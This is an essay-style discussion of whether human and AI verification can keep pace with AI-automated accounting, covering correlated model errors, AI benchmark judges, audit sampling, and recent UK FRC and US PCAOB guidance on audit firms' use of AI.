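In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that people's capacity to check work is becoming the scarce resource in the economy. In their model, what happens to a task depends on the cost of automating it and the cost of verifying the result. The first falls exponentially as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while the second depends on limited human time and experience. The gap between what AI systems can do and what people can afford to check therefore keeps widening.

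They worry most about tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Each firm gains by using the unchecked output, while the hidden errors build up across the economy. The supply of checkers may shrink at the same time. Senior auditors learned their trade by matching invoices as juniors, so a firm that automates junior work trains fewer experts. The experts it still has may teach their skills to the systems that replace them. They think using AI to check AI would not solve the problem, because both may have the same blind spots.

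This argument is theoretical, and much of its conclusion comes from the assumption that human time will continue to limit verification. But researchers who test AI accounting have run into the same limit. Poeltl and colleagues collected about 2,000 attempts at their tasks. Expert marking takes so long that their experts marked only 12 of them against the full list of criteria. An AI judge graded the attempts on most of the criteria.

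There is also some evidence that different AI models make the same mistakes. In one task, seven agents misread the question in the same way and reported a balance of 933.6 million instead of a movement of 26.4 million. In the accounting test, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both gave the floor area of one new lease as the total for the whole company, although different developers built the two models. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same errors.

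The main reason for optimism is that auditors don't have to follow every transaction. Suppose an automated retailer makes 50 million sales a year and reports $10 million of profit that it never earned. Under double entry, the false profit has to appear on the balance sheet, either as overstated assets or as understated debts. If the retailer claims to hold the money in three banks, the auditor can ask those banks, and there would still be only three to ask if sales doubled. Sampling also takes relatively less work as a firm grows, since an auditor can learn about as much from 300 invoices when the firm issues 30 million as when it issues 30,000, provided it issues them all in the same way.

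How well the method works depends on what the firm owns. Cash and ordinary customer debts are easy to confirm. But an automated firm might own mostly software and data that it built itself. No outsider can confirm what those are worth, so the $10 million could be included in an inflated estimate of their value. It could also appear as money owed by a sister company, whose AI system would confirm the debt immediately. Records like Brazil's electronic invoices would help show whether the two companies belonged to a closed circle, but not what the software was worth.

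AI could also make checking cheaper. The AI judge that Poeltl and colleagues used agreed with experts on 96.4% of 1,152 individual judgements, though it missed 11% of the real faults. The judge in an earlier version of the test, described in *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), agreed with experts on 92% of 408 decisions. In one case, an agent had added up the wrong four quarters but reached the expected figure by luck because the quarterly amounts were so similar. The AI judge spotted the error, which a comparison of final answers would have missed.

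That judge also locates each mistake and explains what the spreadsheet should have contained, so a person can confirm the finding quickly without rebuilding the model. The sceptical AI auditors in Christiano's story had no such explanations. But the benchmark judges had an easier job than an auditor, who has to work out the right answer, because they were given a reference solution or a detailed marking scheme.

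Catalini and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for firms with hard-to-value assets and partners who are not independent, and weaker for firms that merely have many transactions.

### What regulators have asked for

Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published guidance on 30 March 2026 for auditors who use generative AI and AI agents. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) calls it the first such guidance from any audit regulator. Barbour's *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies* (2026) reports that the FRC was not reacting to failures it had found in audits. The FRC's 2025 guidance had already covered how firms should document their AI tools, according to Kingsley Napley's *Navigating Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

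The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) distinguishes between a tool that produces bad output, an auditor who misuses good output, and an audit method that breaks the standards even when the tool works. It also warns that in systems with several components, a small error can grow as work passes from one to the next, and an agent that keeps condensing its own notes can drift from its original instructions. In one example, an AI tool assesses each of a company's controls separately and then adds up the results. Because it has not been told to look for weaknesses that the controls share, it may rate the whole system too highly. The same mistake would be easy to make with an automated firm whose ordering, checking and paying agents all ran on one model.

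The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) suggests four kinds of safeguard: system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review. Firms decide how much of each they need. RPC's *The risks and rewards of AI* calls the guidance non-prescriptive and notes that the FRC has also announced a scheme in which firms can test AI tools with the regulator's input.

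The FRC used an AI tool to convert the guidance from a PDF to a web page, and it warns at the top of the page that no person has verified the result and that readers should rely on the original. Skipping verification is a sensible way to save effort when a correct original exists, but a company's accounts often have no such original.

American regulators have moved more slowly. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of listed companies, has amended its standards for audits that use software to analyse large sets of transactions. CalCPA, the California accountants' society, says auditors must investigate the items such software flags and decide whether they indicate misstatements or weak controls. The amendments are not specific to AI, and audit firms assume that the older standards allow them to use AI if they validate it properly. The duty to investigate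 could make AI auditors expensive. If a tool raised 14 false alarms for every real defect, someone on the audit team would have to investigate all 15 items.

PCAOB staff have found that audit firms use generative AI mostly for administration and research, such as drafting memos. In November 2025, board member Christina Ho said the regulator had fallen behind and firms needed clear principles for using AI (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). The acting chair and another member also called for clearer rules that month (Auditor Liability Bulletin, *PCAOB SEIAG Meeting Highlights*, 2025). In December, the acting chair said early results from the year's inspections showed fewer deficiencies at the six largest networks and at other firms the board inspects every year (Auditor Liability Bulletin, *PCAOB Acting Chair Botic Delivers Remarks at the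 AICPA Conference*, 2025). He also mentioned the growing use of AI, but the inspection totals can't show whether AI contributed to the improvement.

The PCAOB got new leadership in February 2026. Its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use audit firms' own assessments of which clients are risky, and told an advisory group that this could allow more inspections (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program*, 2026). It might also direct inspectors away from a client whose AI-kept books seemed in order to its auditor. When the board asked the public what it should work on, dozens of letters listed AI and private equity's investments in accounting firms as top priorities (Bloomberg Law, *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*, 2026). The board updated its standards and research agenda after that consultation (Hagy, *PCAOB updates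 agenda after comment period*, 2026).

A new American standard on how audit firms control the quality of their own work takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000*). Logothetis expects AI to strengthen accounting but thinks it can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*). Both regulators have so far focused on the AI tools that auditors use. When AI keeps a company's books, auditors still have to find evidence from outside the company's own systems.
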